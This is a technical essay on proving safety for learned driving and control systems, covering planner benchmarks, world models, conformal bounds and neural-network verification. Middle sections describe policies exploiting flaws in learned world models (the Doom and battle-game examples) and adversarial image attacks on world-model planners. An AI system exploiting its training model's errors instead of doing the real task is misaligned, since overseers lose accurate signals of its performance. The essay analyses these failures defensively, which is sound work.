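A drone alone on a track has nobody else to predict, but a car does. A common written model of a human driver, the Intelligent Driver Model or IDM, calculates the car's acceleration as:

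A × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver wants, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and s\* is the gap the driver wants to keep. A is the maximum acceleration, and δ controls how quickly acceleration falls as the car approaches v₀. The simulated driver speeds up on an open road and slows down when the gap closes. The formula has no term for a driver who looks at a phone or stops to wave a pedestrian across.

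An experiment in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much this leaves out. The experiment used nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, which scores a car from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. A human driver's recorded movements scored 94 when the other vehicles also followed their recordings, but 80 when the other vehicles followed IDM. The human's movements were the same in both cases, so the score fell because the simulated drivers departed from what the real ones had done and the replayed car could not adjust to them.

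Learned models of road users are not perfect either. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians by trial and error. Compared with real traffic, they scored 0.632 for realism, while recorded human behaviour scored 0.722 and road users that never moved scored 0.501. The trained road users therefore closed only about 60% of the gap between motionless ones and real people.

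### Rule-based and learned planners on nuPlan

Dauner and colleagues' rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, led the field in 2023 despite using such a crude model of traffic. At each step, it combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane to generate 15 candidate trajectories. It simulates four seconds of each, assuming that all other road users keep a constant velocity. The car follows the candidate with the best score for obeying traffic rules, progress and comfort, but brakes hard if that candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds.

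On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scored about 20 points more than the best learned planner. Even IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, did better than the learned planners, most of which were trained to predict what a human driver would do next. They predicted this well, but when they controlled the car, their small errors put it in positions the human drivers had never been in, and the errors grew. PDM-Closed also had an advantage because its scoring rule closely resembles nuPlan's own.

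Policies trained by trial and error in simulation have since overtaken it. *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes DriveRL, a policy that starts from random behaviour and trains in 196,608 simulated worlds at once. Wu and colleagues trained their TerraZero policy in a similar way, without human demonstrations. The table gives scores on Val14, where the other vehicles either follow their recordings or react according to IDM.

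| Planner | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic | Simulates its options while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 76 | 77 | No |
| PlanCNN, the best learned planner in 2023 | 73 | 72 | No |
| PDM-Closed | 93 | 92 | Yes |
| TerraZero (July 2026) | – | 94.2 | No |
| DriveRL (September 2026) | 95.2 | 94.3 | No |
| DriveRL with search | 95.5 | 94.5 | Yes |

DriveRL can beat PDM-Closed without planning as it drives, although planning helps a little. Its optional search samples up to 64 possible actions, simulates five steps for each, and changes DriveRL's choice only if an alternative scores clearly better. Across six nuPlan tests, the search raised DriveRL's average score from 93.0 to 93.6.

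All the planners in the table receive the exact positions of nearby road users, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. DriveZero uses only cameras and learned by imitating trajectories that DriveRL produced. While driving, it proposes 64 trajectories and a trained network scores each one, so it compares options without simulating them. It has no nuPlan score, but on another benchmark, NAVSIM, its best version scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers and 89.1 for PDM-Closed. Traffic in NAVSIM does not react to the car. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that progress is hard to interpret unless systems are tested on the same benchmark, so this result shouldn't be ranked against the nuPlan scores.

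On Val14's ordinary scenes, the learned policies lead PDM-Closed by only two or three points. The gap is much larger on InterPlan, a set of rare situations such as accident sites and jaywalking pedestrians, where TerraZero scored 71 and PDM-Closed 42. A variant of PDM-Closed that evaluates 60 candidates instead of 15 reached 64 on InterPlan, but its Val14 score fell from 92.3 to 91.6. Wu and colleagues call this a "tuning tax", since engineers have to adjust the rules for each kind of traffic. Their own policy was trained on similar hazards, so its result also depended on anticipating the right ones.

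These results probably overstate how well the learned policies would do among real people. DriveRL was trained partly among vehicles controlled by IDM, which also controls the vehicles in nuPlan's reactive test. When the Xiaomi team trained it among more natural, learned drivers, its nuPlan scores hardly improved. The team attributes this to the benchmark's use of IDM, and still chose the more natural training for real cars.

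The comparison also provides little evidence of how much performance a safety guarantee gives up, because PDM-Closed doesn't have one. It assumes that other road users keep a constant velocity, so it doesn't account for a pedestrian who suddenly steps off the kerb. A planner with a proof like the one for RSS, Mobileye's set of driving rules, would have to allow for harder braking and other unwelcome behaviour by the vehicles around it, and would probably make slower progress than PDM-Closed. The drone experiments have the same limitation, since Song and colleagues compared controllers that use models but did not require any of them to have a safety proof.

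Learning also requires computing time and data. DriveRL's training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors. NVIDIA trained its Alpamayo 1 driving model on 80,000 hours of selected recordings, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). KE:SAI trained its own camera-based policy on only 1,800 hours of public recordings, in under a day on eight processors.

But this followed more than 50 experiments, some of which failed. Policies that imitate human driving tend to learn shortcuts. For example, cars in recordings mostly keep their current speed, so a policy can predict well by doing the same, but it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI withheld the car's speed during the first stage of training to counter this. End-to-end learning spares engineers some of the work of writing a model, but they have to find and remove such shortcuts instead, and they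 still have to test the finished policy.

### Is AI lowering the price?

Language models can now do much of the work of writing an explicit model. Given a description of the braking car and recordings from a test track, a language model can write a simulator in ordinary code, compare its predictions with the recordings and revise the code where they disagree. It can also write a probabilistic program, a simulator that includes random choices. Such a program might draw the road's grip from one range in dry weather and a lower one in rain, then use measured stopping distances to calculate which values are likely. Unlike Waymo's learned simulator, either program would give engineers equations and assumptions they can read.

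*Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* applies this idea to systems such as queues. A language model turns a written description into a simulator, and the researchers check the simulated events against rules derived from the same description. This catches mistakes in the code but not in the description, because the simulator and the rules would share those.

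AI has also made proofs much less work to produce. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is about 85 times as long as the seL4 development, which people wrote largely by hand.

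*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof a day after its release. Several independent programs had checked the proof's steps, and two comparison tools had confirmed that its final theorem was identical to the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. But the programs could not establish that Mathlib's statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had examined the statement.

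Verified software uses the same kind of proof checker, so machine-written proofs should reduce the work of verifying a controller and repairing its proof after each update. People would still need to read the specification, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Reading it takes much less work than writing 200,000 lines of proof, though a specification of safe driving is longer and more open to dispute than a statement about prime numbers.

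Showing that a model matches the world is separate work, and making proofs easier doesn't reduce it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns mathematical objects that Mathlib defines exactly, whereas a proof about braking depends on how well the brakes work on wet roads, with worn tyres, in every car the company sells. AI can help choose the tests and fit the model to the results, but the measurements have to come from real cars.

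Engineers can also leave something out of a model without noticing. Bahnam and colleagues simulated 100 flights with each of their racing networks. The average simulated times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's vision errors, which caused some of the real crashes.

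## Do guarantees survive when the model is learned from data?

Guarantees survive in a weaker form. When engineers learn a model from data, they can usually show only that the system will probably stay safe for a limited time, in conditions like those where they collected the data. Unlike the braking equations, a learned model can have millions of parameters with no individual meaning. Engineers therefore have to judge it by its prediction errors, which they can measure only in situations for which they have data.

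### Fitting a model and then using it

In model-based reinforcement learning, engineers often fit the model by minimizing the average squared error of its predictions on recorded data. The system then plans with the model or trains a policy on experience simulated by it.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases. First, one network learned to compress video frames into lists of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list from the earlier ones and the player's actions. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, the data were 2,500 hours of people playing. Next, the team extended the second network to predict the player's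 actions and the rewards, which produced a policy that imitated people. Finally, they froze the model and improved the policy by trial and error on sequences that the model generated.

A joint-embedding model, by contrast, does not have to generate images. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses the current list and an action to predict the next list (*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, 2026). Training reduces the gap between the predicted list and the one the encoder produces from the actual next image. The encoder could make this gap zero by giving every image the same list, so engineers add a term to the training objective to prevent this.

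Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a large model of this kind. *RoboJEPA* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, and that a small amount of robot data was then enough to train a predictor that takes actions into account. An operator gives the robot a picture of the desired result, and the planner searches for actions whose predicted list is close to the picture's list. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a planner that generates images.

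### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far a model can misjudge a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024) state it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* for rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. A discount factor γ makes a reward t steps ahead count γ^t times as much as an immediate one, so a policy's value, which is its expected total reward, is at most 1/(1 − γ). Let ε_R be the model's largest error in the expected reward of any state. Let ε_T be its largest error in the probabilities of the next state, with the differences added up over all possible next states. Then:

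|real value − predicted value| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter, the bound on the error from wrong transitions grows with the square of that number. Suppose the model gets all rewards right but misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step. ε_T is then 0.002, because the sum counts the misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. With γ = 0.99, the predicted value can be off by at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. With γ = 0.999, the limit is 999 out of 1,000, so the bound rules out almost no error.

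Lobel and Parr found that the lemma overcounts, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again at every step. Their corrected limit is:

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

In the second case, the bound is about 500 out of 1,000. Lobel and Parr also construct an example whose error equals the bound, so no one can tighten it without further assumptions.

Their argument also explains the formula that Dalrymple and colleagues use to discount proofs. If the model misplaces a share ε = ε_T/2 of the probability in each step, it agrees with reality with probability at least 1 − ε per step, so a safety proof for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001, this bound is only about 37% for 1,000 steps. For the bound to reach 99.9% over an hour of driving, at ten decisions a second, ε would have to be below about 3 in 100 million.

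The formula is pessimistic because it treats every wrong prediction as a crash. But its guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within the limit ε in every state that the policy can reach, whereas training only makes errors small on average over the recorded data. Any difference from the true value also counts as wrong. If a model predicts a speed of exactly 19.98 metres per second and the car is doing 19.97, the model is wrong with probability 1 and the formula gives no guarantee.

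For speeds and distances, engineers therefore limit the size of the error instead. Suppose each prediction is off by at most η, and the model and policy together multiply any difference between two states by at most L per step. After n steps, the prediction is off by at most:

η(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1))

If η is 1 centimetre and L is 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 centimetres. If L is 1.1, the bound on the error after 50 steps is nearly 12 metres. Schoellig and colleagues describe training methods that limit how strongly a neural network can magnify differences in its input. These methods help if the real system also damps differences. If the system magnifies them, a network with a low limit can't fit it, so η rises.

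### Why optimization finds the errors

A planner chooses the actions with the best predicted results, but a plan can look good either because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose a car compares 1,000 braking plans that would all stop it at the same point, and the model's errors about the stopping points are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 metre. On average, the plan that looks best will stop the car about 3.2 metres beyond the predicted point. Researchers call this problem model exploitation.

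*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a network's predictions of a version of the video game Doom to train a controller to dodge fireballs. In one version of the learned model, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps out of a possible 2,100. In the real game it survived for 193, fewer than the 210 of a policy that moved at random. The monsters in that version of the model never fired, so the controller had nothing to learn from. In other runs, it found ways of moving that made half-formed fireballs disappear. When the researchers made the model's predictions more random, the controller survived only 918 steps in the model but 1,092 in the real game.

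In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game with 206 units and tested it in the real game after every update. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. The model overvalued avoiding fights, and the policy learned to avoid them. Predicted reward, predicted deaths and the model's other internal measures gave no warning. Their correlations with real wins were at most 0.37 in either direction, compared with 0.84 for the number of kills in real games.

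The model predicted about the right number of destroyed towers on its original training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games. Kieto retrained the model continually on the policy's latest real games, which brought this error within 16% and added about 9 percentage points to the win rate. Training also penalized the policy for moving away from its best version so far, which was replaced only when a new version won more real games. The final policy won 70% of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but its opponent also won none from that side when playing against itself. The whole process took about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between versions. This is practical when a failure means only a lost game, but a car company can't rely on real failures to find out that its policy depends on brakes that work only in the model.

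*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, when policies can vary continuously, a world model either ranks every pair of policies as reality does or ranks at least one worse policy above a better one. The only exception is a useless model that rates all policies the same. A model that is cruder than reality, because it rates some better and worse policies as equal, will therefore also rank some pair in the wrong order.

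Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also limits their size. If the model misplaces at most δ of the probability at each step, no reversal is larger than g as long as:

1/(1 − γ) < √(g/δ)

With δ = 0.001 and g equal to a tenth of the largest one-step reward, engineers can plan about 10 steps ahead. Planning 100 steps ahead would require a model a hundred times as accurate. The proof covers only systems with finitely many states and actions. Typical reversals may be much smaller than this worst case.

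Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards when swinging up a two-link pendulum, probably because its planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Hafner and colleagues protected Dreamer 4 differently, penalizing its policy for departing from an earlier one that imitated people while it trained inside the model. Both measures make exploitation less likely, but a proof must also quantify the remaining error.

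### Estimating the error

Gaussian processes provide a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a formula called a kernel specifies how similar. The uncertainty is small near the data and grows with distance from them. Engineers can then require a predictive controller to keep the whole uncertainty band away from obstacles.

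These bounds depend on how well the kernel's assumptions fit the system. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a bumpy road, one stretch of which has no measurements. A method that assumes the right pattern of bumps predicts the missing stretch well, but one that assumes the wrong pattern can give wrong predictions with low uncertainty. Gaussian processes also need about a thousand times as much computation for ten times as much data. They predict only one step at a time, and most methods for extending the uncertainty over several steps are approximate.

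Ensembles are more practical for large networks. Engineers train several networks on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a situation is unlike the training data. A method called MOReL builds caution into the model by making every uncertain action lead to an inescapable bad state. Another, LOMPO, applies the idea to models that learn from images, according to *No Free Checker* (2026). Both rely on the networks disagreeing wherever they are wrong, but networks trained only on dry-road recordings could all make the same wrong prediction for ice.

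### Braking with an estimated deceleration

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the model by testing it on fresh data. Suppose a learned model predicts that the braking car will slow at 7.25 metres per second squared. Engineers run 99 more braking tests and record the size of the model's error in each. If the 90th smallest error is 0.75, they report an interval from 6.5 to 8. The probability that the next test result falls inside the interval, called the coverage, is at least 90%.

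This works because of exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 tests and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. For n tests and an allowed failure rate α, engineers use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A poor model makes the interval wider but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

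Engineers can now repeat the earlier proof with the lowest value in the interval. At 20 metres per second and with a delay of half a second, the safe gap is:

20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6.5) ≈ 41 metres

This is about 6 metres more than the gap for a known deceleration of 8. For any deceleration in the interval, the car needs between 35 and 41 metres to stop, so it always stops short of the obstacle. The proof is as rigorous as before, but its conclusion now holds with a probability of 90%.

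Coverage of 90% is too low for emergency braking, because the car might fail in one stop out of ten. For 99.9% coverage, engineers would need at least 999 tests, and with exactly 999 the interval would have to include the worst error among them. This coverage is still an average over conditions. If 15% of the tests took place on wet roads, an interval could reach 90% overall by covering 99% of dry stops and only 40% of wet ones.

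If all the tests took place on dry roads, the guarantee doesn't apply to wet ones. On a road where the brakes deliver 4 m/s², a car that relies on the 41-metre gap hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, or 45 kilometres per hour. Engineers can lower the bound to 4, as they did for the written model, but that bound comes from their judgement, not the calibration. Changing the policy can also break exchangeability, for instance if a new version brakes more often and heats the brakes. Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests after each update.

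### Reachability on a learned model

Most systems need a guarantee for a whole sequence of states, not just a single number. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) obtain such a guarantee by combining conformal prediction with reachability analysis, which calculates the states a system can reach. They tested their method on seven simulated problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane and flying a drone around obstacles.

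One method trains a network to predict the next state and a policy to earn rewards while keeping the predicted states, with their error margins, inside the safety limits. It then compares the network's predictions with 1,000 real trajectories to calculate an error margin for each time step, so that an entire trajectory stays within its margins with 90% probability. Errors within a trajectory are related, so margins for single steps can't simply be combined to cover the whole trajectory. One solution is to divide the 10% failure rate equally among the steps, which allows 0.2% for each of 50 steps. Another is to treat each trajectory as one data point and use its largest weighted error.

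Next, they take 2,000 new starting states and check whether any predicted state, with its margin, overlaps an unsafe one. If a share p of the N starting states passes, their theorem gives:

probability of staying safe ≥ (p − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here α is 0.1, and δ, set at 0.05, accounts for the chance that the sample of starting states is unrepresentative. If all 2,000 sampled states pass, the result is 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, so there could still be about one failure in six.

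On the pole-balancing task, Ma and colleagues could guarantee safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five other methods they tested gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second. In the drone tests, two of those methods also achieved long guarantees, but only because the drone had learned to stay roughly in place. Ma and colleagues' policies also rarely broke the safety limits over longer runs, which no guarantee covered. Some other methods earned higher rewards on certain tasks but were much less safe.

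The method scales far better than a grid over all states, and one of the seven problems has 72 dimensions. It also accounts for model exploitation, because the calibration trajectories have to come from the policy under test. If that policy exploits the model's errors, the margins grow and fewer starting states pass.

The theorem assumes 90% coverage from every individual starting state, but conformal prediction normally provides it only on average. This weakness seems repairable. If at least 97% of starting states pass and at most 10% of trajectories leave their margins, then at least 87% of trajectories start from a passing state and stay within their margins. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. They assume the system observes its state perfectly, which a car with a camera doesn't do.

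### When the state has no physical meaning

Engineers may not know what the numbers in a learned model's list, z, stand for. If they prove that z never enters a certain region, they can rule out collisions only by also showing that every collision corresponds to a z inside that region. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) therefore states its safety limits in physical terms and checks them through a learned translation from z to a range of likely physical states, so its guarantee depends on that translation being right.

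Sometimes an accurate translation may not exist, because z has lost the information. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how well physical quantities could be recovered from the 32 hidden numbers in a small driving model. A score of 1 meant perfect recovery, and 0 meant no better than always guessing the average. The vehicle's starting speed scored 0.98 early in a sequence but only 0.55 near the end. Its average rate of sideways movement scored about 0.01 throughout. An engineer could hardly use this z to prove that a car never swerves too quickly, although a better translation might recover more.

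*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends changing the model's hidden numbers and testing whether its predictions respond as the physical system would. Recovering a car's speed from those numbers isn't enough, since the model could contain the speed without using it to predict what happens next. High rewards and few accidents aren't enough either.

A physically interpretable model has the translation built in. Peper and colleagues propose four ways to approach one. Engineers can use separate parts of z for the car's own motion, other road users and appearance. They can train the physical part to stay the same when only the brightness changes. They can also use measured positions and speeds as training labels, or ranges where exact values are missing, and divide the generated images into parts that are easier to verify. Peper and colleagues report benefits from all four on two benchmarks.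 But their definition of interpretability requires the translated predictions to match physics exactly, and a trained network will normally leave some error for engineers to bound.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) bounds this error by calibration. It leaves a joint-embedding model unchanged and trains a second network, on recordings with known physical states, to convert the model's predicted lists of numbers into the robot's motion. It then adds calibrated margins around that motion. The guarantee therefore covers physical movement, but it again depends on future conditions resembling the calibration data.

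*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) works in the opposite direction. Its model generates the image that the camera would capture from the physical state. Every other input, such as the lighting, is a physical quantity with a stated range, so engineers can bound the set of possible images at each position and check how the controller responds to all of them. The conclusion applies directly to physical positions, provided that the generated images match those from a real camera. The model learned from simulated images.

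### Attacks on learned models

An attacker can look for a model's errors just as an optimizer does. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes an attack on LeWorldModel, a joint-embedding planner, in a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. The attack altered only the goal image, too slightly for a person to notice, and the success rate fell from 87% to 32%. The planner still worked correctly, but toward the wrong target. Standard checks of the model's prediction error and normal accuracy gave the same results as before, because the attack had not changed the model.

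Not every planner fails so badly. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026), one planner succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts at a task while under attack.

Memory can make an attack last longer. *ARB4WM* (2026) explains that in Dreamer-type agents, a disturbed image can affect the agent's memory and imagined futures as well as its current action. In *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, Parmar (2026) compared models with memory to one that processes each image afresh. A disturbance caused 2.26 times as much error in one model with memory as in the model without it, but only 0.65 times as much in another model with memory whose predictions included randomness. Further training on attacked images reduced the effect in the first model by 59.5%. These were small experiments, but they suggest that a model's design affects how far an attack spreads.

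Conformal prediction doesn't protect against images an attacker chooses, because they are not exchangeable with the calibration images. A proof that covers a range of lighting doesn't help either, because the attacker's changes to the pixels need not resemble a change in lighting. Engineers can cover such attacks by proving that the system stays safe for every image produced by changing each pixel by up to a small amount.

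## What can be shown about a policy that has no explicit model?

Engineers can prove, without a model of the surroundings, that small changes to an image won't change a network's output. They can also test the policy on the road and count its failures. Both methods work on an end-to-end policy whose weights nobody can interpret. The proof covers every input in a chosen set, but it applies to the network's commands rather than to collisions. Road tests measure collisions directly, but they can only put a likely upper limit on how often they happen.

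### Proving a property of a network

A neural network is a fixed formula, so a computer can calculate its output for any single input. Verification concerns infinitely many inputs at once. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem. For a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unacceptable outputs, a verifier tries to show that:

for every x in X, Φ(x) is not in S

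Most of the networks that researchers verify are built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Two of them are enough for a simple braking policy for a car travelling at 20 metres per second:

braking = 0.4 × ReLU(45 − d) − 0.4 × ReLU(25 − d)

Here d is the gap to the obstacle in metres. The formula gives the minimum braking that the car's barrier function required at this speed. This rises from zero at 45 metres to the full 8 metres per second squared at 25 metres or less. Suppose engineers want to prove that the network commands braking of at least 4 metres per second squared for every gap from 15 to 35 metres.

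The simplest method passes ranges of numbers through the network. If d lies between 15 and 35, then 45 − d lies between 10 and 30, and the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The value of 25 − d lies between −10 and 10, so the second ReLU outputs something between 0 and 10. The lowest possible braking then appears to be:

0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 0

This bound is correct but too loose to prove anything useful, because it combines the first neuron's output at a gap of 35 metres with the second's at 15 metres, and no single gap produces both.

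Engineers can tighten it by splitting the range at 25 metres, where the second neuron switches on. Between 25 and 35 metres, the second neuron outputs zero and the first outputs at least 10, so the braking is at least 4. Between 15 and 25 metres, the first outputs at least 20 and the second at most 10, so the braking is again at least 4. The two cases together prove the property for every gap in the range.

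A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on d. Between 15 and 35 metres, the second ReLU never rises above the straight line (35 − d)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. Substituting this line gives:

braking ≥ 0.4 × (45 − d) − 0.2 × (35 − d) = 11 − 0.2d

At 35 metres this equals 4, and at smaller gaps it is larger, so the property follows without a split. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) uses zonotopes, which also preserve such dependencies. A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1, so d becomes 25 + 10ε. These methods need to approximate only the neurons that could be either on or off within the input set.

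If the bounds exclude every unacceptable output, the verifier has proved the property. It may instead find an input that violates the property, which engineers can inspect. If it does neither, it splits the problem and tries again.

### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Each neuron that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce about a quadrillion. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

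One of those problems is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns such formulas into networks. Half of each network calculates the formula. The other half makes a second output positive whenever an input is not 0 or 1, which rules out values in between. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

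This does not mean that verification must take exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT does, but OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes an exponential worst case for splitting, which is best read as a limit of current algorithms.

Verifiers also do much better in practice than their worst case suggests. The main track of the 2026 contest gave 13 tools 3,373 questions about 467 networks, with an average time limit of under two and a half minutes. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds like the one above and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. It decided 3,164 of the questions, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. The table gives some of its results.

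| Property | Parameters per network | Questions decided |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision-avoidance networks (ACAS Xu) give acceptable turn advice | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| A learned barrier function is valid for all states within stated limits | 1,000 to 4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Predictions for a power grid break its limits by no more than a tolerance | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| Estimates in database and video software stay within error bounds or rise with the input | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
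| Small pixel changes don't alter an image's label (CIFAR-100 photos) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| The same, for a large image network (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| The same, for traffic-sign networks with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties of the largest network, but no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and the 36 properties that were settled were all disproved by counterexamples. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties, although another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200.

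Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. One network trained this way labelled 84% of a set of small test photographs correctly. For 66% of the photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels labelled 57% correctly, and the proof for changes of that size succeeded on 35%.

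The verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. Many also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so a tool's answer can differ from what the computer does in borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require the tools to produce proofs that separate programs could check, as Lean checks mathematical proofs.

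AI is also making verifiers easier to build. Vibecheck, the second-place tool, decided 3,108 questions, and its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

### From braking commands to collisions

The proof about the two-neuron network covers every gap from 15 to 35 metres, but it does not establish that the car will stop in time. If the brakes respond immediately and exactly, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that starts 35 metres from the obstacle stops with about 7.5 metres to spare. At the same speed, a car that starts 15 metres away brakes at the full 8 metres per second squared but hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second, because it needs 25 metres to stop. The network satisfies the specification in both cases, so engineers need the equations of motion to determine whether the car will stop in time.

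In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) use the term open-loop verification for checking a network's outputs, which is mostly what the contest tests. Closed-loop verification also covers how those outputs affect the car, and therefore what the network sees next. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can handle sensor noise well at every step and still cause a collision over a long run.

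*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) explains how a closed-loop proof works. A computer starts with a box of possible states and finds the controller's command. It passes the box through the equations of motion, encloses every resulting state in new boxes, and repeats the process. If no box ever touches an unsafe state, and neither does the motion between steps, the controller is safe to the extent that the equations are right. If at some step all the new boxes lie inside the previous ones, the proof holds for all time.

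The boxes are over-approximations, so a failed proof doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. Engineers can't always calculate the exact set instead, because that problem is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches.

Kresse and colleagues also use failed proofs to repair controllers. Blocking the last action before a collision may be too late, so their method works backward to an earlier step where a different command would have avoided the danger. It then changes the controller only in the affected regions of states. They repaired controllers in three simulated tasks, including adaptive cruise control. Each controller gives a single command for all states in a region, which makes the calculation much easier.

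Some contest questions do concern closed-loop behaviour. For these, researchers build the dynamics into the network under test. For one benchmark, on the stability of a small drone, they trained a second network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so the proof applies to that approximation and not to a real drone.

### The set of images that contain a pedestrian

The two-neuron policy receives the gap as a number, so engineers can write its input set as "15 to 35 metres". A camera-based policy receives pixels, and even a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, the size used in the contest's object-detection benchmark, consists of 8,112 numbers. Each can take 256 values, so the number of possible images has more than 19,000 digits.

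They include every image that contains a pedestrian, but nobody can write down a rule that picks those images out. A second network could sort them, but it would also make mistakes, so a proof that relied on it might not cover every real pedestrian.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models. A proof about all inputs is practical only when rules or logical constraints define the input set. Otherwise, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every possible text, and the number of texts grows exponentially with length.

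Engineers therefore usually verify small neighbourhoods of known inputs. They might take one photograph of a pedestrian and prove that the network still detects the person when every pixel changes slightly. The proof would not cover a different pedestrian in a different coat. In a contest benchmark for indoor robots, each of the 100 questions covers the views from a camera that moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning entry decided 99 of them, but a robot that drives across a room moves its camera much further.

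The contest also includes networks that classify sentences, for example to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark converts generated rewordings of each sentence into points (lists of numbers) and uses the smallest box that contains them. α,β-CROWN proved that the classification was correct throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some counterexamples may be harmless, because a box also contains points that match no sentence. A user may also choose a wording that falls outside the box, which the proof does not cover.

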